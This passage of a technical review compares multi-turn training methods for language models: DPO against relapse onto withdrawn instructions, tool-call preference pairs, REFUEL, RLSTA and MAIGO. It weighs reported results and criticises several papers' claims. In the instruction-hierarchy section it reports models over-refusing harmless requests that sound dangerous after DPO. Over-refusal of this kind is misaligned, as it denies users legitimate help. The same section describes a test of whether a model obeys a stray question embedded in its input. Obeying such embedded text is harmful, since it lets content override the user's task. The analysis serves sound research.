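Multi-IF uses three-turn conversations in which the user adds instructions and never withdraws any. The trained model scored 5.7 points below the untrained model at the first turn and 6.4 points below it at the third. Since nearly all of the loss was present at the first turn, the training mainly harmed instruction-following in general and hardly affected how much the model declined over the conversation. Most of the instruction types in these tests were not among the 12 used in training.

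Weaker evidence of the same drawback comes from a small judge model that compared the two models' replies to the opening messages of MT-Bench. It rated the trained model's reply better in 5% of cases and the untrained model's better in 15%, and the rest were ties.

### Mixing the trained and untrained weights

Averaging the trained model's weights with the backbone's can recover some of the lost ability without further training:

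$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the untrained model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fully trained one. Varshney and Yadav chose two values in between before seeing the results. The figures for success, persistence and relapse are from the held-out test.

| $\alpha$ | IFEval | Multi-IF, turn 3 | Success | Persistence | Relapse |
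|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 40.0% | 29.0% | 0.799 | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 70.6% | 40.7% | 41.3% | 0.885 | 0.152 |
| 0.75 | 68.6% | 37.4% | 39.7% | 0.857 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 66.0% | 33.6% | 37.0% | 0.834 | 0.094 |

The half-and-half model recovered most of the IFEval loss and all of the loss at turn 3 of Multi-IF. It also had higher persistence and conversation success than either of the models it came from, but it lost the entire reduction in relapse. Neither mixture met the experiment's criterion, which required an IFEval score within two points of the backbone's and relapse reliably below the backbone's.

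The choice of $\alpha$ therefore depends on which mistakes matter most. The half-and-half model produced the most conversations without any error. The fully trained model would be better where acting on a cancelled instruction does more harm than missing an active one.

*MemSFT* (2026) found a similar trade-off after fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on biology instructions. The training raised the model's biology score from 6.6 to 32.1 but cut its IFEval score from 85.7 to 44.0. Applying only 40% of the weight change restored IFEval to 85.4 and kept just under half of the biology gain. Applying 20% kept almost none of the gain.

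Varshney and Yadav suggest adding general instructions to the training data instead, but did not try it. This is a reasonable idea because Shi and colleagues had success with the original model's own answers to general instructions, but nobody has tested whether it would preserve the reduction in relapse.

### Other instructions and larger models

A model could handle a withdrawn instruction about content, such as a request not to mention the cost of the roof repair, differently from the formatting rules in this experiment. The conversations are also short, and the scripted user states each change explicitly. Real users often change their minds less clearly, for example by asking for something that conflicts with an earlier request.

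Both models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters. Stronger models may relapse so rarely that there is little to repair, as Zhu found in tests with code. Testing whether SFT would make them relapse more would require comparing them before and after training.

Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, trained larger models on a wider range of changes. The training conversations last 30 turns and cover style and content as well as format. They also include exceptions for a single reply and rules that apply only under some condition. A language model writes the user's messages. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters first learn through SFT to write the current state at the start of their reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for correct states and for replies that fit those states. The reward for the reply is essentially

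$$R = \text{weighted persistence} - \lambda \times \text{weighted relapse}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for following a withdrawn instruction, and recently changed instructions receive more weight. Like the DPO pairs, this penalises a reply for enacting a rule that no longer applies.

The trained models' performance declined much less on SEQUOR, a test of long conversations in which the user adds and replaces constraints. Over the first 30 turns, the share of turns in which Qwen3-32B satisfied every constraint fell by 32.5 points without the training and by 3.0 points with it. The models also improved on single-turn tests of complex instructions, whereas Varshney and Yadav had found worse performance on IFEval. The broader training data may explain the difference, but the two studies used different benchmarks.

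Yang does not report relapse rates and compares only the untrained models with the finished ones. The results therefore don't show whether SFT alone would have increased relapse in the 32-billion-parameter model, or how much of the improvement came from penalising relapse.

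## When does preference optimisation help, and when does it do harm?

Preference optimisation teaches a model whatever separates the preferred replies from the rejected ones, so its effect on conversational state depends on how those replies differ. For example, Varshney and Yadav's relapse pairs reduced relapse, while pairs that only rewarded following active constraints increased it. Most preference datasets contrast something else, such as a better and a worse answer to the same question.

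### Pairs from general chat data

People in conversation keep checking that they understand each other by asking what the other person meant, asking for more detail, or saying "I see". In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted these clarifications, follow-ups and acknowledgements. A model that doesn't check has to guess, and early guesses caused many of the failures in Laban and colleagues' sharded conversations.

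To see how training affects this habit, Shaikh and colleagues used conversations between people seeking emotional support and human supporters. At each of the supporter's turns, the model received the real conversation so far and wrote the next message, which GPT-4 classified. The main score, Cohen's kappa, measures how well the model and the human supporter agree on when to check, so a model can't do well just by asking questions constantly.

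The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They tested ten versions of the model from each stage. Agreement with the human supporters showed no trend during SFT, but it fell for all three kinds of message as DPO went on. The frequency of the checks changed less consistently:

| Share of messages | Human supporters | After SFT | After DPO |
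|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifications | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The paper's general statement that preference optimisation made checks rarer is therefore wrong for Mistral, where only follow-ups declined. It holds for a second group of models, based on Llama 7B and trained on human preferences, in which DPO lowered the frequency of checks by an average of 12.1% and agreement by 42.5%.

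The Mistral evidence comes from a single training run. DPO also started from the SFT version with the highest agreement, so part of the decline could be regression to the mean. But the preference data are a plausible cause. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones, so the pairs slightly favoured replies without questions. Nobody tested whether removing this imbalance would stop the decline.

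General preference pairs can still make a model better in conversations, as single-turn DPO did for Olmo in TurnWise. The two results are compatible because the final requests in TurnWise rarely call for a clarifying question.

### Pairs about whose instruction wins

Another kind of preference pair teaches a model which source to obey when instructions conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) ranks five sources: the platform's policies, the developer's instructions, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. In each pair, the preferred reply follows the higher-ranked source and the rejected reply follows the lower-ranked one.

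Their version of DPO demands a wider gap between the two replies when the violation is more serious:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta - \delta(i,j)\big)\big], \qquad \delta(i,j) = \alpha\,(j-i)(4-i)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the preferred reply's log-ratio minus the rejected reply's, as in ordinary DPO. The higher source is at level $i$, counting from 0 at the top, the lower one is at level $j$, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If a tool output overrides the platform's policy, $\delta$ is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8, but if it overrides the user, $\delta$ is only 0.3.

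Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT and then with either standard DPO or this weighted form. The model resolved 33.2% of conflicts correctly after SFT, 81.4% after standard DPO and 83.8% after weighted DPO. The SFT figure is low partly because the model gave an empty reply about half the time. Excluding empty replies, the SFT figure was 56.2%.

The effect of SFT resembles what Varshney and Yadav found with withdrawn constraints. In one test, the model has to carry out a task on a text and ignore a stray question in it, such as what the largest bone in the human body is. The untrained model answered the question in 57.7% of cases, the SFT model in 93.6%, and the standard DPO model in 13.1%. SFT had made the model follow whatever instructions appeared in its input, and DPO with suitable preference pairs reversed this.

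DPO also made the model refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The model complied with 80.6% of these before DPO, 41.2% after standard DPO and 55.6% after the weighted version.

### A larger drop on the second turn?

Bolliger and Jäger also ran MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each followed by a second request that builds on the first. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 10.

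| Version of Llama | First turn | Second turn | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 7.88 | 6.84 | 1.04 |
| Released model with new marker tokens | 8.03 | 6.79 | 1.24 |
| SFT | 7.96 | 6.51 | 1.45 |
| Standard DPO | 8.10 | 6.63 | 1.48 |
| Weighted DPO, main version | 8.30 | 6.55 | 1.75 |
| Weighted DPO, simpler weights | 8.00 | 6.23 | 1.78 |

The drop from the first-turn score to the second-turn score is larger in every trained version shown than in the released model, but little of this is clearly due to DPO. Most of the increase between the released model and the standard DPO model had already appeared after SFT. Standard DPO then raised the second-turn score slightly and the first-turn score more, which widened the drop by 0.03.

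The model in the second row differs from the released one only by 12 extra marker tokens in its vocabulary. The MT-Bench prompts don't use these tokens, yet the model's score drops by 0.20 more, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The weighted versions drop by about 0.3 more than standard DPO. With 80 questions, one judge and one training run per version, this is only weak evidence of harm.

According to Bolliger and Jäger, DPO probably trains the model to commit to its first answer and resist revising it. They didn't test this, and they note that single-turn training data may have contributed. The preference pairs could also have taught the model to favour earlier text, which is the wrong rule when a user changes an instruction. In at least some of the test prompts, the higher-ranked instruction comes first. If the training prompts follow the same order, a model could satisfy many of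 the pairs just by favouring earlier text. Testing this would require shuffling the order of the sources in the training prompts.

### Pairs built for conversations

*Parrot* (2023) was an early attempt to build preference pairs around the use of earlier turns. Each pair contains a preferred reply that uses the conversation correctly and a rejected one that ignores the context, invents context, or misunderstands it. General quality alone isn't enough to distinguish the two replies, so training on these pairs pushes the model towards using the earlier turns.

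*DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that call software tools. Suppose a user wants to know the fuel cost of a road trip, and the tool needs the distance, the car's fuel efficiency and the fuel price. The model should call the tool if the user has given all three, and ask for any that are missing. If the available tools can't do the job, it should say so.

The 16,794 pairs cover two opposite mistakes. The rejected conversation either calls the tool with invented values when details are missing, or asks for details again when the user has already supplied them all. A model therefore can't do well by always asking for details or always calling the tool.

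Jung and colleagues compared DPO with further SFT on the preferred conversations alone, starting from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B:

| Training | Correct tool call | Asks for missing details | Declines when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 84.3% | 63.9% | 82.6% |
| More SFT on preferred conversations | 45.7% | 80.6% | 91.3% |
| DPO, without adjustments for length | 85.7% | 80.6% | 87.0% |
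| Full method | 85.7% | 91.7% | 91.3% |

Further SFT taught the model to ask for details as often as the basic form of DPO did, but nearly halved its rate of correct tool calls. This is probably because the SFT examples showed the model how to ask questions but didn't penalise unnecessary ones. The DPO data included unnecessary questions as rejected examples, and DPO avoided the drop in correct tool calls.

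The test is small. Every score for asking is a multiple of 1/36 and every score for declining is a multiple of 1/23, so there were probably only 36 cases of asking and 23 of declining. The rise from 63.9% to 91.7% would then be 10 more correct replies. The drop in tool calls after more SFT is more convincing because it involves roughly 27 of 70 cases. Each result comes from one run on a Korean benchmark.

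The benchmark also supplies a correct history before each reply, so it can't show whether the model recovers from its own mistakes.

### When a whole conversation is labelled bad

Jung and colleagues' pairs compare whole conversations, which makes it harder to tell which reply caused a rejection. Suppose an annotator rejects a version of the residents' conversation because the final summary has bullets, although the first summary, the rewrite and the advice about eggs were fine. If DPO adds up the log-ratios of all four replies, it lowers the probability of the good replies along with the bad one. Good replies would also appear in preferred conversations, so some of this noise would average out over many pairs, but training would need more data.

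The simplest solution is to use the same conversation for the preferred and rejected examples, up to the reply being compared. The shared replies then contribute equally to both examples and cancel, so only the difference in turn 8 affects training. This works well for relapse because the mistake is visible in the reply itself.

Other mistakes become visible only later. A model might assume in turn 2 that the summary is for the builders, write something that looks reasonable, and have to start again at turn 6. An annotator who sees only turn 2 may prefer this confident reply to a clarifying question. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* proposes learning from preferences between two full conversations, because preferences for single turns can miss these later consequences.

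*SDPO* (2025) applies DPO to selected stretches of simulated social conversations, such as negotiations. It finds a faulty reply in a bad conversation, generates new continuations from that point and keeps the best one. It then trains only on the stretch that made the difference. This excludes most of the irrelevant turns, but the method still depends on identifying the faulty reply correctly.

Poorly chosen negative examples can also do harm in tasks other than conversation. *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies* (2025) compared training methods on two tasks, moving through a grid and sharing control of a racing car. DPO and a related method risked making the model worse when they lacked valid negative examples. They also struggled to recover the original model's variety of behaviours. These tasks involve many steps but no user who changes instructions,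 so the results are only indirect evidence about conversational state.

### Why the DPO derivation needs changing

Ordinary DPO avoids calculating the normalising term $Z(x)$ because both replies answer the same prompt. Two conversations may start with the same prompt, but they diverge after the first reply, and the user's later messages can differ too.

To see what changes, let $s_t$ be the conversation up to the point where the model writes reply $a_t$. Let $V(s_t)$ be the best total reward the model can expect from there on, after paying the price for moving away from the reference model. For the best policy $\pi^*$, the reward for one reply is

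$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

The last term averages over what the user might say next. Adding up the rewards for $T$ replies, numbered from 0, gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V(s_t)-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t)\big]\Big)$$

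$V(s_0)$ is the same for two conversations with the same opening, so it cancels, just as $Z(x)$ does in ordinary DPO. The final sum generally doesn't cancel. Each of its terms measures how much a user message improved or worsened the model's prospects relative to what was expected. If one user answers a question clearly and another answers vaguely, the first conversation may go better even though the model's replies were equally good. If we only add up the log-ratios, we wrongly attribute this difference to the model's replies. The problem disappears only if the user's messages are completely predictable from the conversation so far.

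*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* makes the related criticism that DPO treats each interaction as a bandit problem, in which the model makes one choice and receives a reward, with no later turns to consider. The paper proposes treating the conversation as a game in which two players compete over all its steps.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) deals with the leftover normalising terms by giving the turns different weights. Jung and colleagues use its weight for turn $t$,

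$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{1-\gamma^{\,T-t}}{1-\gamma^{\,T}}$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and three replies, the weights are 1, 0.86 and 0.57, so earlier replies count more. Jung and colleagues then divide by the sum of the weights, which gives 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24, because otherwise longer conversations would tend to have larger totals. They also require a minimum gap between the preferred and rejected conversations.

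The division helps with length but weakens the theoretical justification for the weights. When conversations differ in length, it divides their leftover constants by different numbers, so the constants no longer cancel.

The turn weights alone lowered the score for asking from 80.6% to 77.8%, a difference of probably one case. Adding the division raised it to 83.3%, and adding the minimum gap raised it to 91.7%. The gains therefore seem to come more from practical adjustments than from a faithful derivation. Jung and colleagues suggest that the turn weights mattered little because their benchmark supplies a correct history, so early mistakes can't accumulate.

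### Does standard DPO tie a model to outdated history?

In *DZ-TDPO*, Liao (2025) argues that standard DPO is inherently bad at handling changes in a conversation. For example, if a user who said they love spicy food later mentions a stomach ache, the model should update its advice. According to Liao, DPO's fixed $\beta$ holds the model to its earlier behaviour, and the many tokens of old history outweigh the few recent ones during training.

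Liao's remedy has two parts. The first changes the loss for a pair at turn $t$ of a conversation with $T$ turns:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\log\sigma(\beta_t\,\Delta)\big], \qquad w = e^{-(T-t)/\tau}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0\big[1-(1-\alpha)\,w\big]$$

$\Delta$ is again the difference between the log-ratios, $\tau$ controls how quickly older turns lose influence, $\beta_0$ is 0.1, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. A pair at the current turn has a weight of 1 and a $\beta_t$ of 0.03. With $\tau = 8$, a pair eight turns back has a weight of 0.37 and a $\beta_t$ of about 0.074. Recent pairs therefore count more and let the model move further from the reference.

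The second part changes the model's attention by subtracting a penalty that grows with distance from the current position, so the model attends less to older text. The penalty does not apply to the system prompt.

Liao tested these changes on Phi-3.5, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, using long conversations from the Multi-Session Chat dataset. A judge model compared the trained model's replies with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no overall difference. Perplexity rises as a model assigns lower probability to real text it hasn't trained on.

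| Method | Win rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 22.1 |
| Standard DPO | 45.8% | 102.3 |
| SimPO (no reference model) | 46.4% | 101.2 |
| Liao's loss only | 50.2% | 101.1 |
| Liao's loss and attention change | 55.4% | 26.0 |

The full method did best, but the results don't support Liao's explanation of why standard DPO did badly. DPO's loss scores only the two replies. The conversation history affects the probabilities of those replies, but its tokens have no terms of their own in the loss, so it is unclear how they could outweigh recent tokens just by being more numerous. The reference model's input also includes the whole conversation, with the mention of the stomach ache, so keeping the trained model close to it doesn't mean keeping it close to the reply the reference model would have produced before the user's condition changed.

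SimPO provides a more direct test because it has no reference model to constrain it, yet its perplexity rose almost as much as standard DPO's. Training with Liao's loosened loss also gave nearly the same perplexity. A simpler explanation is that all three losses can fall while the preferred and rejected replies both become less likely.

The pairs may also have been poorly suited to teaching a model to keep up with new information. The preferred reply is the real one from the current turn, while the rejected reply is a random one from at least five turns earlier. Liao discards pairs in which the two are similar. Many rejected replies are therefore probably off topic, and a model can learn to avoid them without learning to notice when a user's circumstances have changed. A more useful rejected reply would answer the same question using the outdated information.

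The new loss may not do what Liao intends, because the preferred reply always comes from the current turn. If $t$ refers to that turn, then $t = T$ for every pair, so the weight is always 1 and $\beta_t$ is always 0.03. The loss then reduces to standard DPO with a smaller $\beta$, and the rate at which older turns lose influence has no effect.

The paper is also inconsistent about how a change of mind should affect $\tau$. In its formula, a new message that resembles an earlier one shortens $\tau$, so older turns lose influence faster. Elsewhere, the paper says similar messages such as "I love apples" and "I do not love apples" lead to slower decay.

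Most of the improvement came with the attention change, which raised the win rate by 5.2 points and nearly restored the original perplexity. But reducing attention to old text could also make a model forget instructions that still hold. Liao checked for forgetting with 15 samples in which the model had to recall a fact from the first turn, and it succeeded every time, even after 8,000 tokens. This result is hard to reconcile with the formula if distance is measured in tokens, as the paper indicates. The penalty would then remove practically all attention to a fact that far back, unless the first turn was also exempt.

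On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method won only 50.8% of comparisons, and Liao didn't run standard DPO on that model. Varshney and Yadav, by contrast, reduced relapse using DPO with a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1, so a model can learn to drop old instructions even with a fixed $\beta$.

### Later training can undo earlier training

Further fine-tuning may undo a successful repair. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained with SFT and DPO one after the other on different data. Each stage reduces only its own loss, so the second can undo part of what the first achieved.

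They define the combined loss as

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of DPO. They prove that for some datasets, DPO followed by SFT stays a fixed distance above the lowest possible combined loss, however long each stage lasts. The proof uses a simplified model and shows that this can happen, not that it always does. If training instead chooses at random between a DPO step and an SFT step, with probability $\lambda$ of choosing DPO, the distance shrinks towards zero.

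The experiments with Llama-3-8B suggest that the difference can be large. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the models' replies to those in a preference dataset 57% to 66% of the time when the stages ran in sequence, and 82% to 88% of the time when the researchers combined the losses or alternated between them. MMLU scores differed by only a few points. Combining both losses at every step took up to 58% longer than training in sequence, while alternating added little time.

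None of these tests used multi-turn conversations, but the result still matters for a company that fine-tunes a released chat model on its own examples. If the developer used DPO to reduce relapse, the company's SFT might undo the improvement, especially if its examples contain no withdrawn instructions. Including some relapse pairs throughout the new training seems sensible, but nobody has tested whether it works.

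### The conditions for a successful repair

The best evidence of repair comes from applying DPO to a model that can already do most of the task. In both Varshney and Yadav's experiments and Jung and colleagues', SFT came first. Jung and colleagues also tried leaving it out:

| Model | Correct calls, DPO only | Correct calls, SFT only | Correct calls, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.9% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
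| Company model, 8 billion parameters | 31.4% | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| Company model, 3.1 billion parameters | 35.7% | 77.1% | 74.3% |

DPO alone did not teach the models to call tools properly. Llama handled Korean poorly before SFT, which explains part of its failure, but the company's models had learned Korean from the start.

The pairs also need to include both the mistake that developers want to remove, as the relapse pairs did, and the opposite mistake. After DPO, the larger company model asked for missing details more often, but the rate at which it correctly declined impossible requests fell from 91.3% to 82.6%. Only about 7% of the pairs trained it to decline. The fall probably represents just two test cases, so this imbalance is only a possible cause.

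These repairs cover formatting rules in conversations of up to eight turns, and the next step in a tool request when the earlier conversation is correct. None of the experiments used preference pairs about a promise the model had made. For the residents' conversation, the preferred reply in such a pair could wait for the user's confirmation, while the rejected reply emails the summary straight away. A second pair, in which the user has already confirmed, would need a rejected reply that keeps waiting.

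## What other methods restore multi-turn behaviour?

Reinforcement learning and self-distillation have both closed much of the multi-turn gap. DPO on the same kind of conversation helped little or did harm. But these methods mostly teach a model to combine details that arrive over several turns. Dropping a withdrawn instruction is a separate problem, and the most effective method for it changes the prompt, not the model.

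### Training on the rest of the conversation

The usual way to apply preference optimisation to a conversation is to treat everything before the last reply as one long prompt and train only on that reply. Another model or a person usually wrote the earlier replies in the dataset, but in use the model has to continue from its own replies, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called covariate shift. Training only on the last reply also gives no credit to an early reply that makes later ones easier, such as a clarifying question.

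Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, introduced a method called REFUEL to deal with both problems. One round works as follows:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user for up to five turns.
2. The software returns to a randomly chosen turn $h$, where the model writes a second reply, and this new conversation also runs to the end.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
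4. Training adjusts the probabilities of the two replies at turn $h$ to reflect the difference between the scores.

The loss for one pair is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h\mid s_h)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y'_h\mid s_h)}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2$$

Here $s_h$ is the conversation up to turn $h$, $y_h$ and $y'_h$ are the two replies, and $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the conversations they led to. $\pi_t$ is the model before this round, and $\eta$ controls how much the round can change it. With $\eta = 5$ and a score difference of 0.2, the loss is zero when the two log-ratios differ by 1.

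A helpful or unhelpful simulated user can still affect either reply's score. But both replies start from the same history, and this random variation averages out over many pairs. REFUEL therefore avoids the leftover terms that complicate DPO on whole conversations.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with REFUEL and had GPT-4 compare its replies with the original model's in 500 conversations. REBEL, one of the baselines, uses the same loss as REFUEL but trains the model only on the last reply.

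| Method | Earlier turns in training | Replies compared | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last reply | dataset | dataset | 51.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| DPO, last reply | dataset | model's own | 56.2% | 48.8% | 51.6% |
| DPO, last reply | model's own | model's own | 56.8% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| REBEL, last reply | model's own | model's own | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
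| REFUEL, second round | model's own | model's own | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

DPO's win rate rose about 6 points when it compared the model's own replies, and about 2 more when the model also wrote the conversation history. REFUEL beat REBEL by 2.4 points, which is a small margin for a test of this size. Win rates measure general quality, so a model could win while breaking a word limit set in turn 1.

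### Do the model's own replies get in the way?

More recent methods use the model's single-turn behaviour as the target. If a model can solve a problem from one complete message, that behaviour can be used to train it to solve the same problem over a conversation.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, tested how much a model's earlier replies contribute to the gap. They deleted all of an untrained model's earlier replies from its sharded conversations and had it answer the final message again. Accuracy rose from 16.8% to 54.5% on tool calls, from 60.2% to 78.0% on maths and from 38.2% to 43.2% on database queries. It also rose from 74.4% to 79.9% on code, though the evidence for that gain was less conclusive. The user's messages were the same in both versions, so the model's own replies caused much of the loss. This may also be why Laban and colleagues' recap, which left those replies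 in place, helped less.

In an example from *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy and supplies the details over several turns. The model wrongly assumes that insurance covers 80%. When the user finally gives the hourly price, the model still applies the invented discount and answers $600 instead of $3,000.

GPT-4o, used as a judge model, attributed more than 70% of the wrong final answers in the tests to earlier replies. This figure covers only problems that the tested models usually solved in a single turn.

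### RLSTA: rewarding agreement with the single-turn answer

Chen and colleagues' method, RLSTA, trains the final reply in four steps:

1. The researchers collect conversations and keep those in which the model does worse than it would with all the information in one prompt.
2. The model writes eight alternative final replies.
3. Each reply earns 1 point for a correct answer, plus up to 1/8 of a point for being probable under the single complete prompt.
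4. Training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely. This form of reinforcement learning is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

The extra reward is 1/8 of

$$R_s=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid q,y_{<i})\right)^{1/n}$$

where $q$ is the complete prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply. For a three-token reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, $R_s$ is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. A correct reply would then earn about 1.09 points and a wrong one 0.09. The invented insurance discount would usually lower $R_s$, because nothing in the complete prompt suggests it.

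Chen and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 500 or 600 maths conversations each. They tested the models on conversations where the user adds details, and on others where the user first gives wrong values and then corrects them. The table shows maths accuracy for two of the models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, details added | Qwen2.5-7B, values corrected | Llama-3.2-3B, details added | Llama-3.2-3B, values corrected |
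|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 66.9% | 47.0% | 58.5% |
| SFT | 74.0% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 51.9% |
| DPO | 63.3% | 52.2% | 55.9% | 36.8% |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 80.3% | 83.6% | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| RLSTA | 85.7% | 82.2% | 64.9% | 64.0% |

Chen and colleagues found that DPO made all four models worse at handling corrections, although Varshney and Yadav had used it to reduce relapse. The preference pairs may explain this, because the preferred reply was a correct single-turn answer pasted into the conversation and may have been an unlikely continuation for the model. Unlike Varshney and Yadav, Chen and colleagues don't describe an SFT stage before DPO that would have made such replies more likely. They also tried only one DPO recipe, so the result doesn't show that better pairs would fail.

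Most of RLSTA's improvement over the untrained models also appeared with ordinary GRPO. The single-turn reward added 1.7 to 5.3 points, averaged over the maths and code tests. It may be more useful where no program can check the answer, since a version without the correctness reward performed about as well as the full method. RLSTA changed single-turn maths scores little, by between −0.9% and +3.3% in relative terms.

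### Found in Conversation: distilling from one message to many

*Found in Conversation* starts with SFT on sharded maths conversations. While information is missing, the assistant in these examples says so or asks for a particular detail. Its final reply is usually a correct answer that the model itself wrote when it was given all the shards in one message.

The second stage is self-distillation, in which the original model teaches the version in training:

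1. The student goes through the sharded conversation and writes its own intermediate replies.
2. The teacher sees all the shards in one message and writes an answer.
3. Both models assign probabilities to each token of that answer, the student after the conversation and the teacher after the single message.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over the answer's tokens. For a teacher distribution $p$ and a student distribution $q$, it is

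$$D_{\text{JS}}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_v p_v\log\frac{p_v}{m_v}+\tfrac12\sum_v q_v\log\frac{q_v}{m_v},\qquad m_v=\frac{p_v+q_v}{2}$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. If there were only two, and the teacher gave them 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gave each 0.5, the divergence would be about 0.10. Unlike RLSTA's single reward for a whole reply, this gives the student feedback on every token.

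The maths results cover 103 problems with ten conversations each. "One message" means all the shards in a list.

| Model | Sharded, before | Sharded, after | One message, before | One message, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.2% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9% | 78.7% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 77.8% |
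| Phi-4-14B | 61.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 88.0% |

The paper's headline figure, 92% to 100% of single-turn performance, is the trained model's sharded score divided by the original model's one-message score. It applies only to maths. For the smallest model, the 100% also does not reflect a loss of 7.6 points when all the information comes in one message.

SFT alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's sharded score from 44.7% to 55.6%, and self-distillation raised it to 71.7%. Self-distillation reached only 60.0% when fixed intermediate replies replaced the student's own. As with REFUEL, training on the model's own conversations seems to matter. The study has no DPO baseline. Telling the models to wait for all the information lowered accuracy for three and raised it for two.

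The trained models also improved on database queries and tool calls after some further SFT in each area. Part of that gain comes from learning the required answer format. OLMo and Phi, for example, ended up scoring higher on sharded tool calls than they originally did on one-message tool calls.

### MAIGO: learning from a cleaned history

The distillation stage of *Found in Conversation* trains the model only on the final answer. MAIGO also trains the model on its intermediate replies, so that later replies build on a better conversation history. The teacher in MAIGO is a version of the model whose weights are a slowly updated average of the model's own.

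1. The model writes its replies throughout a sharded conversation.
2. For an intermediate reply, the teacher sees the user's messages so far but none of the model's earlier replies. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's.
3. For the final answer, the teacher also sees the complete single-message task.
4. In about a fifth of training steps, both see just the complete task, which helps preserve single-turn ability.

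MAIGO gives less weight to intermediate replies on which the model and teacher strongly disagree. If $\delta$ is a reply's average disagreement in log-probability and $\tilde\delta$ is the median for the conversation so far, the reply's weight is $\tilde\delta/(\tilde\delta+\delta)$. A reply at the median gets a weight of 1/2, and one with three times the median disagreement gets 1/4.

Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on maths, tool calls, database queries and code, using 100 training steps for each. These are average accuracies:

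| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, full prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, sharded | Qwen2.5-3B, full prompt | Qwen2.5-3B, sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 52.8% | 66.0% | 43.5% |
| SFT | 77.5% | 53.0% | 63.3% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 79.0% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 46.1% |
| RLSTA | 79.4% | 57.6% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| MAIGO | 78.6% | 66.1% | 67.5% | 58.2% |

MAIGO did best by a wide margin and had little effect on average single-turn accuracy. It also raised Llama-3.1-8B's sharded average from 50.7% to 66.1%. Removing the training of intermediate replies lowered the larger Qwen model's sharded average by 4.5 points. Zheng and colleagues didn't test DPO.

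Tool calls account for much of MAIGO's lead over RLSTA. On the larger Qwen model, MAIGO scores 8.5 points higher over all four tasks, but only 3.9 points higher when the tool-call task is excluded. RLSTA may also have been at a disadvantage. It improved that model's sharded maths score by only 6.5 points in this comparison, compared with 21.9 in Chen and colleagues' own tests, although the test procedures differed.

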